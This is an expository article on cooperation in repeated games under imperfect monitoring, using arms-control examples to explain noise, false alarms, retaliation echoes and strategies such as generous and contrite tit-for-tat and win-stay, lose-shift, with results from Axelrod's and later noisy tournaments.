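# Imperfect Monitoring and Noise in Cooperation Between Rivals

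## Repeated games when conduct is seen imperfectly

In cooperation under imperfect monitoring, rivals try to keep an agreement when neither can see clearly whether the other is keeping it. For example, two oil producers might promise to limit output, or two states might promise not to build a certain missile. Both gain if both keep the promise, but each would gain more by breaking it unnoticed. Their evidence about each other, such as a market price or a satellite photograph, is inconclusive. In game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, such cases are modeled as repeated games, in which the same players face the same decision again and again.

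### The prisoner's dilemma

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, devised the basic game and in early 1950 had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). The name "prisoner's dilemma" comes from a later illustration in which a prosecutor tempts each of two prisoners to confess against the other. In the arms version, each of two states either cooperates by keeping to an agreed limit or defects by secretly exceeding it. The numbers below show each outcome's value, first to State A and then to State B.

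| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps the limit, A gets 3 by keeping it too and 5 by cheating. If B cheats, A gets 0 by keeping the limit and 1 by cheating. A therefore does better by cheating, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both cheat and get 1, when both could have had 3. Any payoffs with the same ranking produce this result. From highest to lowest, they are: the temptation to cheat alone (5), the reward for joint restraint (3), the punishment for joint cheating (1), and the "sucker's payoff" for restraint against a cheat (0).

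A promise made beforehand doesn't change the payoffs unless someone can enforce it. No one can enforce promises between states, so the political scientist Kenneth Oye, in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, looked for conditions under which governments bind themselves without a higher authority. The main condition is that they deal with each other repeatedly.

### Repetition and the threat of punishment

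A state that expects to face the same rival next year has something to lose by cheating now. How much depends on its discount factor, δ, which is the weight between 0 and 1 that a player gives to the next round's payoff relative to this round's. δ can also be the chance that there will be a next round. In that case, the game lasts two rounds on average when δ is 0.5 and ten when δ is 0.9.

Take the harshest possible threat. Each side cooperates until the other defects once, and from then on defects for ever. Game theorists call this strategy grim trigger. Assume for now that both sides see every move perfectly. If both cooperate throughout, each collects

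3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ).

A state that cheats today collects 5 at once and 1 in every later round:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ / (1 − δ).

Cooperation holds if the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, or **δ ≥ 1/2**. At exactly 1/2, both sums equal 6. At 0.9, cooperating yields 30 and cheating 14, while at 0.3, cooperating yields about 4.3 and cheating about 5.4. In general, the threshold is the gain from cheating (here 5 − 3) divided by the difference between the temptation and punishment payoffs (here 5 − 1).

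The threat is also credible, because the best reply to a rival who will defect forever is to defect. John Nash saw most of this very early, in comments on a draft of Flood's report. He described the grim strategy and observed that it forms an equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by changing strategy alone, as long as the players do not know which round is the last. If they do know, neither has any reason to cooperate in that round, hence none in the round before it, and so on back to the first. Oye thinks this matters little between states, because they seldom know when their dealings will end. He gives more weight to whether the payoffs stay stable. Rival military budgets look like a repeated game, whereas a surprise attack that would cripple the victim looks much more like a single round.

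Passing the threshold does not guarantee cooperation. Permanent defection by both sides remains an equilibrium however patient they are, and so do many mixtures of cooperation and defection, a result known as the folk theorem. In laboratory experiments, many subjects open by defecting even when δ is above the threshold. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from 15 papers with 2,415 subjects, all under perfect monitoring. For a game in which grim trigger needs a δ of only 1/3, they estimated that experienced players would cooperate in the opening round about 20% of the time at a δ of roughly 0.1, 50% at 0.5, which is well above the threshold, and 81% at 0.9.

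Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, took a first step towards realism by modelling treaty enforcement with a detection lag, during which a violator benefits because the other side can neither notice the violation nor respond. With the payoffs used here, the threshold is still 1/2, but it now applies to discounting over the whole lag. A government that values next year's payoff at 0.8 of this year's can sustain an agreement whose violations are detected within three years (0.8³ is 0.51), but not one whose violations stay hidden for four (0.41). Fearon also argues that patience makes agreements easier to enforce but harder to reach, since a lasting deal gives governments more reason to hold out for better terms.

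### The forms of noise

In Fearon's model, players detect every violation eventually and never mistake honest conduct for cheating. Noise is any random gap between what a player meant to do and what the other player sees. It can hide a violation or make honest conduct look like cheating, and its different forms call for different remedies.

Suppose A and B have agreed not to flight-test missiles over more than 1,000 kilometres. A crew in B enters the wrong settings, and a missile meant to fly 900 kilometres flies 1,100. Both governments track it and know that it broke the limit. This is an **implementation error**, in which a player does something other than what it intended and both sides see the act. Now suppose the missile flies 900 kilometres as planned, but A's radar measures 1,100. This is a **perception error**, in which a player acts as intended but the other side sees something else.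 B knows what A has to complain about after the crew's mistake, but may not know that there is a complaint after the radar's.

Modellers often simplify implementation errors. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (2025) models cooperation through reputation and assumes that players who mean to cooperate sometimes fail, perhaps for lack of resources, while those who mean to defect always succeed. In missile programmes, however, a state that intends to cheat may also fail, for example because its rocket explodes on the launch pad. Papers also classify errors differently. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2023) classifies it as misperception when a low-level commander acts more aggressively than the leadership wants. By the definitions above, this is an implementation error if both sides see what the commander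 did.

Monitoring can fail in two ways. When the radar reads a 900-kilometre flight as 1,100, it produces a **false alarm**, a signal of cheating when there was none. If B deliberately fires a missile 1,100 kilometres while the radar is down for repair, the result is a **missed violation**, cheating that produces no signal. Statisticians call these Type I and Type II errors, and *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) applies those terms to repeated games. Some models give both errors the same probability, as *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) does for two groups who each get a noisy report of the other's last act. In practice, reducing one error usually increases the other. An analyst who calls a violation on thinner evidence will catch more cheating but also accuse more innocent rivals.

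It also matters who sees the evidence. If A and B run a tracking station together and its readings reach both capitals at once, each reading is a **public signal**, meaning that both sides see it and both know that both have seen it. A photograph from A's own secret satellite is a **private signal**, which only one side sees. B cannot tell what A believes it saw, and may take A's response for an unprovoked attack on the agreement. Acemoglu and Wolitzky reserve the word "misunderstanding" for this uncertainty about what the other side has perceived. The mathematics is much harder for private signals. As Capitaine and colleagues recount, theorists extended the folk theorem to public signals provided, roughly, that the signals help to distinguish one player's cheating from another's. For private signals they needed other approaches, such as letting the players talk or assuming that the signals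 are almost perfect.

Some disputes that look like noise arise because the parties disagree about what counts as a violation. Oye's example is the Basic Principles Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. The two countries had markedly different ideas of what would break it, so better monitoring would not have helped.

### What an alarm is worth

Suppose that 5% of rivals in B's position cheat in a given year, and that A's monitoring raises an alarm against 80% of those who cheat and 10% of those who comply. If an alarm sounds, the chance that B cheated is about 30%, though many people would put it near 80%.

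Of 1,000 such rivals, 50 cheat, and 40 of those set off the alarm. The other 950 comply, but 95 of them set it off too. Only 40 of the 135 alarms, or about 30%, are therefore genuine. Honest rivals so outnumber cheats that even a modest error rate among them produces more false alarms than real detections.

The same sum works in odds, which makes it easier to see what drives the result. Before the alarm the odds of cheating are 1 to 19. The alarm multiplies them by the **likelihood ratio**, the number of times more probable a bad signal is after cheating than after compliance. Here that is 80% divided by 10%, or 8, so the odds become 8 to 19. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

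| Share of rivals who cheat | Cheating detected | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 10% | 30% |
| 5% | 100% | 10% | 34% |
| 5% | 80% | 1% | 81% |
| 20% | 80% | 10% | 67% |

Cutting false alarms to 1% makes an alarm much stronger evidence of cheating, while perfect detection barely improves it. The last row shows a problem for diplomacy. Two governments can look at the same radar trace, know the same things about the radar, and still disagree about whether the trace more likely shows cheating or error, because one of them trusted B less to begin with.

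A second, independent alarm multiplies the odds of cheating by 8 again, bringing the probability to 77%. If one badly calibrated radar produced both alarms, the second adds almost no information.

### The dilemma

The 5% chance of cheating in the example depends partly on how rivals expect A to respond to alarms. Letting this alarm pass seems fair, since there is only a 30% chance that B cheated, but a rival who learns that A lets alarms pass can cheat more safely.

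Deterrence weakens as cheating becomes less likely to be punished. Suppose there are no false alarms and a round of cheating brings on permanent punishment with probability q. With the earlier payoffs, cooperation then requires δ ≥ 1/(1 + q). This is the earlier threshold of 1/2 when detection is certain (q = 1), and it rises to 0.56 with 80% detection. If A still detects 80% of cheating but acts on only half of its alarms, q falls to 0.4 and the threshold rises to 0.71. Rivals with a δ between 0.56 and 0.71 could keep the agreement if A acted on every alarm, but not under this more lenient policy.

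The central problem is that ignoring weak evidence invites cheating, while acting on it can punish states that complied. If two states both comply and each faces a 10% chance of a false alarm per round, the first false alarm will come after about five rounds on average. Under grim trigger, that alarm ends cooperation for good, though neither state cheated. Tit-for-tat, a milder rule that cooperates first and then copies the other side's last observed move, can still turn one mistake into a long exchange of punishments.

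Collecting more evidence before acting eases the conflict. Capitaine and colleagues give the example of anti-doping authorities, which track an athlete's blood values over time and impose sanctions only when the accumulated record makes clean behaviour sufficiently unlikely. They also designed two testing rules for repeated games, each with a limitation. One keeps the chance of ever punishing a loyal player below a chosen ceiling, but they could show that it deters only cheating that follows a constant pattern. The other deters any pattern of cheating but sets no such ceiling over the life of the game. Waiting for evidence also lets a cheat keep collecting 5 a round.

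### When each side prefers restraint

Unlike the states considered so far, some rivals would not cheat against a restrained opponent even if they were sure of getting away with it. Suppose a secret lead in missiles costs a great deal and brings little usable advantage, so that cheating against a restrained rival is worth 2 instead of 5. The best reply to restraint is then restraint (worth 3 rather than 2), while the best reply to cheating is still to cheat (worth 1 rather than 0). Game theorists call this an assurance game, or stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only together, though each can catch a hare alone. In the simplest version, a hare is worth the same whatever the others do. In *The Stag Hunt*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms also allows for versions like this one, in which a lone defector has no competition and so does slightly better than when others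 defect too.

Joint restraint is an equilibrium here even in a single round and without any threat, but each side must be confident enough that the other will show restraint. If A thinks B will do so with probability p, A's expected payoff is 3p from restraint and 2p + (1 − p) from cheating, so A should show restraint only if p is at least 1/2. The payoffs in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example (4 for a shared stag, 3 for a hare, 0 for waiting alone) raise the threshold to 3/4. In a single-round prisoner's dilemma, no level of confidence is enough, because a state gains by cheating even when it is certain its rival will show restraint.

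Noise therefore weakens the threat that keeps both sides cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma, while in the assurance game it weakens each side's belief that the other is holding back. Governments rarely know which game they are in. Acemoglu and Wolitzky build this uncertainty into their model by letting each side be either "normal", with assurance-game preferences, or "bad", a type that always takes the hostile action. If either side thinks it likely enough that the other is bad, both turn hostile, even when both are normal. An alarm is then evidence of both what the rival did and what kind of rival it is.

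States can sometimes change the game they are playing. Oye, drawing on Robert Jervis, points out that a state that buys defensive instead of offensive weapons reduces both its own gain from a surprise attack and its rival's fear of one, and that a prisoner's dilemma can become a stag hunt when the gains from exploitation fall. He also passes on a warning against assuming that every rivalry is one of these two games. Some rivals prefer an arms race to mutual restraint, which he calls Deadlock, and he advises analysts to rule that out before they ask why cooperation failed. Better monitoring cannot save an agreement in Deadlock, because at least one side does not want what the agreement offers.

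## How one false alarm becomes lasting retaliation

### Why tit-for-tat won

Tit-for-tat became famous through two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod described in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). He asked game theorists for programs to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used above, and matched every program against every other. Fourteen programs entered, some of them very elaborate, and the simplest, tit-for-tat, had the highest average score. Axelrod circulated the results and held a second tournament, which drew 62 entries from six countries. Several entrants tried to improve on tit-for-tat, but Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto submitted it again unchanged, and it won again. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025) reports a rerun of the original Fortran code in which tit-for-tat also came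 first, though one other strategy did unexpectedly badly.

Tit-for-tat cannot outscore its opponent in a match, because it defects only after the opponent has. It won because its matches went well for both players. Axelrod (2000), in *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory*, writes that never defecting first was the best single predictor of a program's score. Grim trigger never defects first either, yet it came 7th of 14 in the first tournament and 52nd of 62 in the second, where it ranked lowest of the programs that never defected first. Some opponents defected occasionally to see what they could get away with. Tit-for-tat punished them once and went back to cooperating, whereas grim trigger never cooperated with them again. Programs also did better when they answered a defection at once, although Axelrod had expected to conclude that they should be slow to anger.

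Tit-for-tat's victories depended partly on which programs entered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a neural network trained on a later library of strategies would have beaten it in either tournament. A more serious limitation here is that every program knew exactly what its opponent had done. Axelrod had included a program that moved at random to allow for error, but in *The Complexity of Cooperation* (1997) he concedes that this missed the problem of players who misread a move or fail to make the one they intended.

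### One error, round by round

Suppose A and B both play tit-for-tat and both cooperate in round 1, but a false alarm leads A to believe that B defected.

| Round | A | B | Payoffs to A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperates | cooperates | 3, 3 |
| 2 | defects | cooperates | 5, 0 |
| 3 | cooperates | defects | 0, 5 |
| 4 | defects | cooperates | 5, 0 |
| 5 | cooperates | defects | 0, 5 |

In round 2, A punishes a defection that never happened. B sees an unprovoked defection and punishes it in round 3, and A then punishes B's punishment. The two keep taking turns defecting, and each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3. Axelrod calls this an echo and compares it to blood feuds between clans, which can last for generations.

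Only another error can break the pattern. In round 4, A defects and B cooperates. If B's monitoring misses A's defection, both sides cooperate in round 5 and the alternating retaliation ends. If A instead receives a second false alarm, both defect from round 5 on, earning 1 point each per round. One missed violation would then only bring back the alternation, so a return to mutual cooperation takes two missed violations.

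The pattern also depends on the timing of moves. In the table, both sides move at once. Axelrod thinks this suits an arms race in which each government observes the other and sets a new budget every year. In a crisis, states are more likely to take turns. Neill (2001) points out in *Optimality Under Noise* that when tit-for-tat players take turns, a single error immediately starts a run of mutual punishment. A defects by mistake, B defects in response, A then defects in response to B, and neither side has a cooperative move left to copy.

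### Why rarer errors only delay the damage

To find the long-run result, follow one move through the simultaneous game. A copies B's opening cooperation in round 2, B copies A's move in round 3, and so on, like two clerks copying a message back and forth. A's opening move makes the same journey in the opposite direction. Suppose each copy has a probability ε of coming out reversed, whether the copier misread the last move or bungled its own. After n copies, the chance that a message still reads "cooperate" is

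p = ½ + ½(1 − 2ε)ⁿ.

For any ε between 0 and ½, the last term shrinks towards zero and p approaches ½. The errors in the two messages are independent, so all four outcomes of the game become equally frequent. Each player's average payoff is then

(3 + 0 + 5 + 1) / 4 = 2.25,

which is what two players would get by tossing coins. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, found that tit-for-tat's performance "deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low noise levels". The error rate affects only how long the deterioration takes. The table gives the expected payoff in a single round after n rounds of copying.

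| Error rate | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds | After 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.35 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 1% | 2.90 | 2.38 | 2.25 |
| 0.1% | 2.99 | 2.90 | 2.38 |

Cutting the error rate to a tenth gives the players about ten times as many rounds before an error. When they take turns, only one message passes back and forth, so they spend about half their time in mutual cooperation and half in mutual punishment. For small error rates, their long-run average payoff is about 2.

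The loss from retaliation depends on how much the players value future rounds. With errors at 1%, a player with a discount factor of 0.9 still gets a weighted average of 2.91 a round, because most of the damage comes in later rounds, which have little weight. At 0.99 the average drops to 2.53. Patience makes the threat of punishment effective, but it also increases the loss from prolonged retaliation.

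The calculation assumes that false alarms and missed violations are equally likely, which is rarely true of real monitoring. Let α be the chance of a false alarm after cooperation and β the chance of missing a defection. In the long run, each player then cooperates in a share β/(α + β) of rounds. The monitoring described earlier, with 10% false alarms and 80% detection, gives a share of two-thirds and a payoff of 2.56. Reducing false alarms to 1% raises the payoff to 2.95. Keeping them at 10% but raising detection to 100% lowers the payoff to 1, because retaliation ends only when a punishment goes unnoticed. Better detection therefore hurts two states that both play tit-for-tat and never mean to cheat, although it would still help against a rival who meant to cheat.

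### Noise in the tournaments

Axelrod tested the effect of noise by rerunning his first tournament with a 1% chance that a player would misperceive any given move. The programs defected much more, but to his surprise tit-for-tat still came first. It fell into long echoes of retaliation, but another misperception often ended them. Many of the other programs were less forgiving and took longer to return to cooperation.

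This is compatible with the fall to 2.25, because a tournament ranks programs against each other, and tit-for-tat could keep its place while its score dropped if its rivals coped no better. The matches were also too short for the average to fall that far. Over 150 rounds with 1% errors, two tit-for-tat players would average about 2.5. Axelrod's result shows that tit-for-tat was a good choice among those programs, none of which had been designed for noise, but it is weak evidence of how two governments using it would fare with each other.

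Tit-for-tat did worse in later tournaments that added noise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one by Donninger in which each move had a 10% chance of being altered, and tit-for-tat finished sixth of 21. The programs above it included one that waits for two defections in a row before retaliating and two versions of Downing, which estimates how its opponent responds to its moves and had done badly in Axelrod's noiseless tournaments. In a 1995 paper reprinted in *The Complexity of Cooperation*, Jianzhong Wu and Axelrod reran the second of those tournaments with a 1% chance that each move would be reversed. A version of tit-for-tat that leaves some defections unpunished outscored all 63 original programs, including tit-for-tat itself.

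Downing's improvement fits a 1987 result by Jonathan Bendor. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he proved that a player facing error-prone opponents can gain by basing its decisions on a longer history than tit-for-tat uses. Tit-for-tat depends only on the opponent's last move, so its response to a bad signal is the same after a hundred quiet rounds as after a hundred violations. Bendor also modelled players who never see each other's moves and must infer them from their own randomly varying payoffs, much as a firm might guess from its sales whether a competitor has cut prices.

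His later *Uncertainty and the Evolution of Cooperation* (1993) considers strategies more generally and finds a sharp trade-off under imperfect monitoring between being cooperative and being hard to exploit. It also finds that noise can help certain strategies that never defect first. In the copying model, for example, errors can free two tit-for-tat players from mutual defection that would otherwise last for ever.

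### Echo, escalation and mistrust

A retaliation spiral is a series of mutual punishments that starts with an error and continues because each side answers the other's last punishment. Tit-for-tat produces an echo, in which the punishments stay the same size. People also use "spiral" for exchanges in which the punishments grow, and for hostility that begins without an observation error.

Whether an exchange grows depends on how strongly each side reacts. The British physicist Lewis Fry Richardson modelled arms races with equations in which each country builds in response to the other's arms. In a simplified version, each reply equals the other side's last step multiplied by a reaction coefficient, k. Suppose A wrongly believes that B has added 100 missiles, and each side then responds to the other in turn.

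| k | First reply | Fifth reply | Tenth reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 80 | 33 | 11 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1.25 | 125 | 305 | 931 |

Let k be the size of each side's reply relative to the step it thinks its rival took. After a single error, the replies die out if k is below 1 and continue at the same size if k is exactly 1. If k is above 1, they grow, and even a tiny mistake eventually leads to a large build-up. Keeping k below 1 does not protect against errors that recur. If k is 0.8 and each side overestimates every step by 10 missiles, the replies settle at 40 missiles, since 0.8 × (40 + 10) = 40.

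If the two sides react differently, the product of their coefficients determines whether retaliation grows or shrinks. If one state answers at 1.5 times the provocation and its rival at 0.6 times, each full exchange multiplies the step by 0.9, so the retaliation shrinks. One side can therefore damp a spiral without the other's agreement. Axelrod recommends a response slightly smaller than the provocation for this reason, and cites Richard Betts's proposal that the United States move one division to Europe for every three that the Soviet Union mobilised. At that ratio, the exchange would shrink unless the Soviet Union answered each American division with three or more of its own. This approach requires moves that vary in size, which the basic prisoner's dilemma lacks, and a smaller punishment may also deter less.

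Robert Jervis's spiral of mistrust can begin even when both sides see every weapon correctly. It grows out of the security dilemma, in which nations seek security, as Axelrod puts it, "through means which challenge the security of others". Suppose A buys missiles because it fears B. B counts them accurately but doesn't realise how threatening its own forces look, so it can think of few peaceful reasons for the purchase. It judges that a hostile A would be three times as likely to buy them as a peaceful A. If B initially thought there was a 20% chance that A was hostile, one purchase raises its estimate to 43% and a second to 69%. But a peaceful A that feared B would have been just as likely to buy the missiles as a hostile one, so B's estimate should have stayed at 20%. B then arms in response, and A may make the same mistake about B.

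The three processes call for different remedies. Cutting false alarms prevents many echoes, and a smaller response can stop an escalation that a false alarm has started. Neither corrects B's mistake about A's motives, because B counted the missiles correctly. To correct it, B needs evidence that a hostile state would be unlikely to produce, or a better understanding of how its own weapons look to A. The processes can also reinforce each other, because a government that already thinks its rival is hostile is more likely to read an ambiguous signal as a violation and may respond more harshly.

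The case of a South Korean airliner on 1 September 1983 shows how hard it is to tell processes such as echoing and escalation apart in practice. The plane strayed over the Soviet Union by mistake, and Soviet forces shot it down, killing all 269 people aboard. Wu and Axelrod, in *The Complexity of Cooperation*, use the case to illustrate how one error can have serious consequences. In the same sentence, they write that the two superpowers "echoed their anger" and call the exchange a brief but sharp "escalation", although these are different processes.

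Like a retaliation spiral, the case began with an error, but a civilian crew from a third country made it. Soviet radar correctly detected a foreign aircraft in Soviet airspace. The Soviet government maintained that the aircraft was on a spy mission, an interpretation that came more from existing mistrust than from a faulty signal. Shooting down an airliner was far out of proportion to the trespass, so the first reply had a coefficient well above 1. The United States answered with denunciations and diplomatic penalties but did not use force. If the exchange was as short as Wu and Axelrod describe, the later coefficients were probably below 1, because an equal-sized echo would have continued until another error stopped it. The episode therefore looks more like one violent overreaction followed by damping than like two tit-for-tat players caught in an echo.

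## Generosity, contrition and win-stay, lose-shift

Two tit-for-tat players cannot end an echo by themselves. Tit-for-tat is forgiving, meaning that it returns to cooperation after punishing, as soon as the other side cooperates. But it lacks leniency, which means not punishing the first bad signal. Game theorists have tried several small changes to the rule. All repair at least some errors, but some also let a cheat exploit them in ways that tit-for-tat does not.

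### Generous tit-for-tat

A player using generous tit-for-tat always cooperates after the other side cooperates. After a defection, the player cooperates with a fixed probability, g, and otherwise retaliates. *Is it Accidental or Intentional?* (Au and Nau, 2006) traces the rule to Molander, who proposed mixing tit-for-tat with unconditional cooperation.

If g is too high, cheating pays. Write T, R, P and S for the temptation, reward, punishment and sucker's payoffs (5, 3, 1 and 0), and suppose that the rival is very patient and that both sides see every move. A rival who defects once gains T − R, or 2 points. In the next round it meets retaliation with probability 1 − g, and retaliation costs it R − S, or 3 points. The single defection doesn't pay if 3(1 − g) is at least 2, so g can be at most 1/3. A rival who always defects collects 5 when the generous player lets the last defection pass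 and 1 when it retaliates, which averages less than 3 as long as g is below 1/2. The highest safe value is the smaller of these limits:

**g = min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)} = min{1/3, 1/2} = 1/3.**

Now take the false alarm that trapped the tit-for-tat players. A wrongly believes that B defected, and retaliates with probability 2/3. If A does, B retaliates with probability 2/3, and so on. The expected number of retaliations is

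2/3 + 4/9 + 8/27 + … = 2.

Each retaliation gives the two players 5 and 0 points instead of 3 and 3, so the false alarm lowers their combined score by 2 points on average. If each move has a 1% chance of being reversed, two generous players average 2.97 a round in the long run, compared with 2.25 for two tit-for-tat players. With 10% errors, the generous players still average 2.74. Even a little generosity helps. *Unbeatable cooperative strategies under noise* (Timmermans, 2021) gives g = 10% as the usual setting, and at that level the long-run average with 1% errors is 2.91.

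One side can also adopt the rule alone. If A is generous and B plays strict tit-for-tat, only A can end the echo, and an error leads to four or five retaliations on average, depending on who made it. That is more than the average of two when both sides are generous, but A doesn't need B's agreement or trust.

### Contrite tit-for-tat

The economist Robert Sugden proposed a different repair in 1986, in which a player accepts punishment for its own mistake. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, set out the rule using each player's "standing", which is either good or bad. Both players start in good standing, and a player who cooperates is always in good standing afterwards. A player who defects keeps its good standing only if the other player was in bad standing, because the defection was then a justified punishment. Any other defection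 leaves the player in bad standing. The rule, called contrite tit-for-tat, is to defect only when in good standing against a player who isn't.

Suppose A defects by mistake in round 2 and both sides see it.

| Round | A | B | Standing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperates | cooperates | both good |
| 2 | defects by mistake | cooperates | A bad, B good |
| 3 | cooperates | defects | both good |
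| 4 | cooperates | cooperates | both good |

A accepts one punishment without retaliating, and both players then return to cooperation. Each player scores 5 points over rounds 2 and 3 instead of 6.

The same rule fails after a perception error. Suppose A cooperates in round 2 but B's monitoring reports a defection. B punishes A in round 3 and considers the punishment justified. A knows that it cooperated, so it treats B's move as an unprovoked defection and punishes it in round 4. B saw A cooperate in round 3 and thinks the matter was settled, so it treats A's punishment as a new offence. The players then alternate defections as tit-for-tat players do, and average 2.5 points. In the missile example, contrition would work after B's crew entered the wrong settings, because B would know it was at fault, but it would fail after A's radar misread a legal flight.

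Standing also requires the players to agree about their past moves. Boerlijst and his co-authors point out that in a long run of alternating defections, only the player who began it is in bad standing, and no fixed number of recent moves is enough to identify that player. If two governments each thought the other had started the exchange, both would punish and believe they were justified.

Contrition does very well when everyone agrees about what happened. Boerlijst and colleagues simulated populations in which strategies spread according to their scores and random new ones kept appearing, with a 0.1% rate of implementation errors. Each run started with unconditional defectors. Contrite tit-for-tat or close variants of it prevailed at the end of 79 of 100 runs when the temptation payoff was 5.5, and 71 when it was 3.5. These runs contained no perception errors, so they provide little evidence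 about rivals who watch each other through satellites and informers.

### Win-stay, lose-shift

A player using win-stay, lose-shift, also known as Pavlov, responds to its own last payoff rather than to the other side's move. It repeats its last move if that move earned 5 or 3, and switches if it earned 1 or 0. It therefore cooperates after rounds in which both sides made the same move and defects after rounds in which they differed.

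Suppose both players use win-stay, lose-shift. If A defects by mistake in round 2, A earns 5 and keeps defecting, while B earns 0 and switches to defection. Both defect in round 3 and earn 1, so both switch back to cooperation in round 4. After a false alarm, cooperation returns in the same way, one round later. Neither player has to know who made the error or whether there was one, because mutual defection leads both to switch back.

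Nowak and Sigmund (1993), in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift*, found that Pavlov was unexpectedly successful in long evolutionary simulations. Besides correcting mistakes, it exploits unconditional cooperators. After an accidental defection against one, it earns a payoff of 5 and keeps defecting. They count this as an advantage, since unconditional cooperators would otherwise spread through a Pavlov population and allow defectors to invade. Between states it looks more like a drawback, because a government following the rule would commit a violation by accident, meet no objection, and continue.

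The more serious weakness appears against a rival who always defects. The Pavlov player earns 0, switches to defection, earns 1, switches back to cooperation, and repeats the cycle. The defector alternates between 5 and 1 and averages 3, the same as it would have earned by cooperating. The threat is too weak to deter even occasional cheating. Defecting once against a Pavlov player and then following the rule yields 5 + δ over two rounds, while cooperating yields 3 + 3δ, so cheating is better for every discount factor δ below 1. If the temptation were 4 instead of 5, the rule would deter any rival with a δ above 1/2.

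Boerlijst and his co-authors designed a stricter version, Prudent Pavlov, which returns to cooperation only after two rounds of mutual defection. It recovers from both kinds of error and, with the payoffs used here, deters rivals with a δ above about 0.62. An unconditional defector still gets a free success every third round. The table shows how many points the two players lose in total under each rule after the same single error.

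| Rule | Loss from one implementation error | Loss from one false alarm | Average payoff to a rival who always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1 a round until another error | 1 a round until another error | 1 |
| Generous tit-for-tat (g = 1/3) | 3 on average | 2 on average | 2.33 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | 2 | 1 a round until another error | 1 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Prudent Pavlov | 9 | 9 | 2.33 |

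None of these rules both recovers from false alarms and limits a constant defector to 1 point. Contrite tit-for-tat comes closest, but only as long as both sides see the same actions.

### The rules in noisy tournaments

A rule's performance also depends on its opponents. Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared generosity, contrition and Pavlov in their rerun of Axelrod's second tournament with 1% noise. They added an ecological simulation in which a program's share of the population grows with its score, so programs that cope with errors become more common over the generations. Pavlov was not robust, but generous tit-for-tat was highly effective against opponents that had not adapted to noise. Once the opponents had adapted, contrite tit-for-tat did even better, because it restored cooperation quickly without the risk of exploitation.

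The order makes sense if we trace an error between a contrite player and an ordinary tit-for-tat player. When the contrite player errs, it accepts the punishment and cooperation resumes. When the tit-for-tat player errs, the contrite player punishes it, the tit-for-tat player retaliates, and the two keep retaliating in turn. Contrition therefore corrects only the contrite player's own errors, whereas a generous player can end a cycle of retaliation that either side started.

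In *When in Doubt*, Bendor, Kramer and Stout (1991) ran a separate tournament of 13 strategies under noise. Tit-for-tat did rather poorly, and the effective strategies were generous in the broad sense that they cooperated more than their partners did.

A recent rerun suggests the opposite. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight and colleagues repeated the tournament with the original code and 1% noise. Tit-for-tat fell from first place to 28th, and the average rate of cooperation dropped from 75% to 65%. The winner, a program that had come 47th in 1980, cooperated only 61% of the time, and programs that cooperated less than their partners tended to do better. The most likely explanation is the mix of programs entered. A few could absorb an isolated error, such as tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row. But the field did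 not include generous tit-for-tat, which outscored all 63 programs in Wu and Axelrod's rerun at the same noise level. If so, cooperating a little less than average was best only among the strategies entered. Knight and colleagues also note that the comparison is unfair to the original entrants, many of whom would have built in error correction if the rules had included noise.

The best amount of generosity varies with the setting too. Gevers (2020), in *Effects of Noise on Cooperation in Harsh Environments*, simulated players on a grid who met only their neighbours and died if they ran out of energy. Harsher conditions favoured more generous players, including a version of tit-for-tat that forgave 60% of defections. When errors or potential defectors became more common, contrite players were the most successful. As in the other contests, noise altered players' actual moves, the condition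 that suits contrition.

### Telling accident from intention

Generous tit-for-tat forgives defections at random, regardless of whether they were probably accidents. Au and Nau wrote a program that estimates whether a defection was an accident before responding to it. They draw on a British officer's memoir of the First World War. During an informal truce, a salvo from the German side landed near the British trench, and a German soldier climbed onto his parapet to apologise and blame the Prussian artillery. In their view, the apology convinced the British because the German infantry had kept the peace until then.

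The Derived Belief Strategy is a program that learns regularities in the opponent's recent behaviour, such as "cooperates whenever we both cooperated last time". When a move breaks an established regularity, the program counts the violation and keeps treating the opponent as unchanged instead of retaliating at once. If the opponent next behaves as expected in the same situation, the count returns to zero. If the violations continue past a threshold, the program treats the opponent's policy as changed and responds to the new one. The most successful version had a threshold of four.

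Au and Nau entered the Derived Belief Strategy in a 2005 competition with 165 programs, 200 rounds a match and a 10% chance that any move would be reversed. Each program received its opponent's move as actually played but was not told when noise had reversed its own, so it could record a cooperation where its opponent recorded a defection. This causes the same problem for contrition as a perception error does. The Derived Belief Strategy came third with an average of 408 points a match. The two programs above it each had 19 accomplices that sacrificed their own scores to raise the leader's. Tit-for-tat came 33rd with 388.

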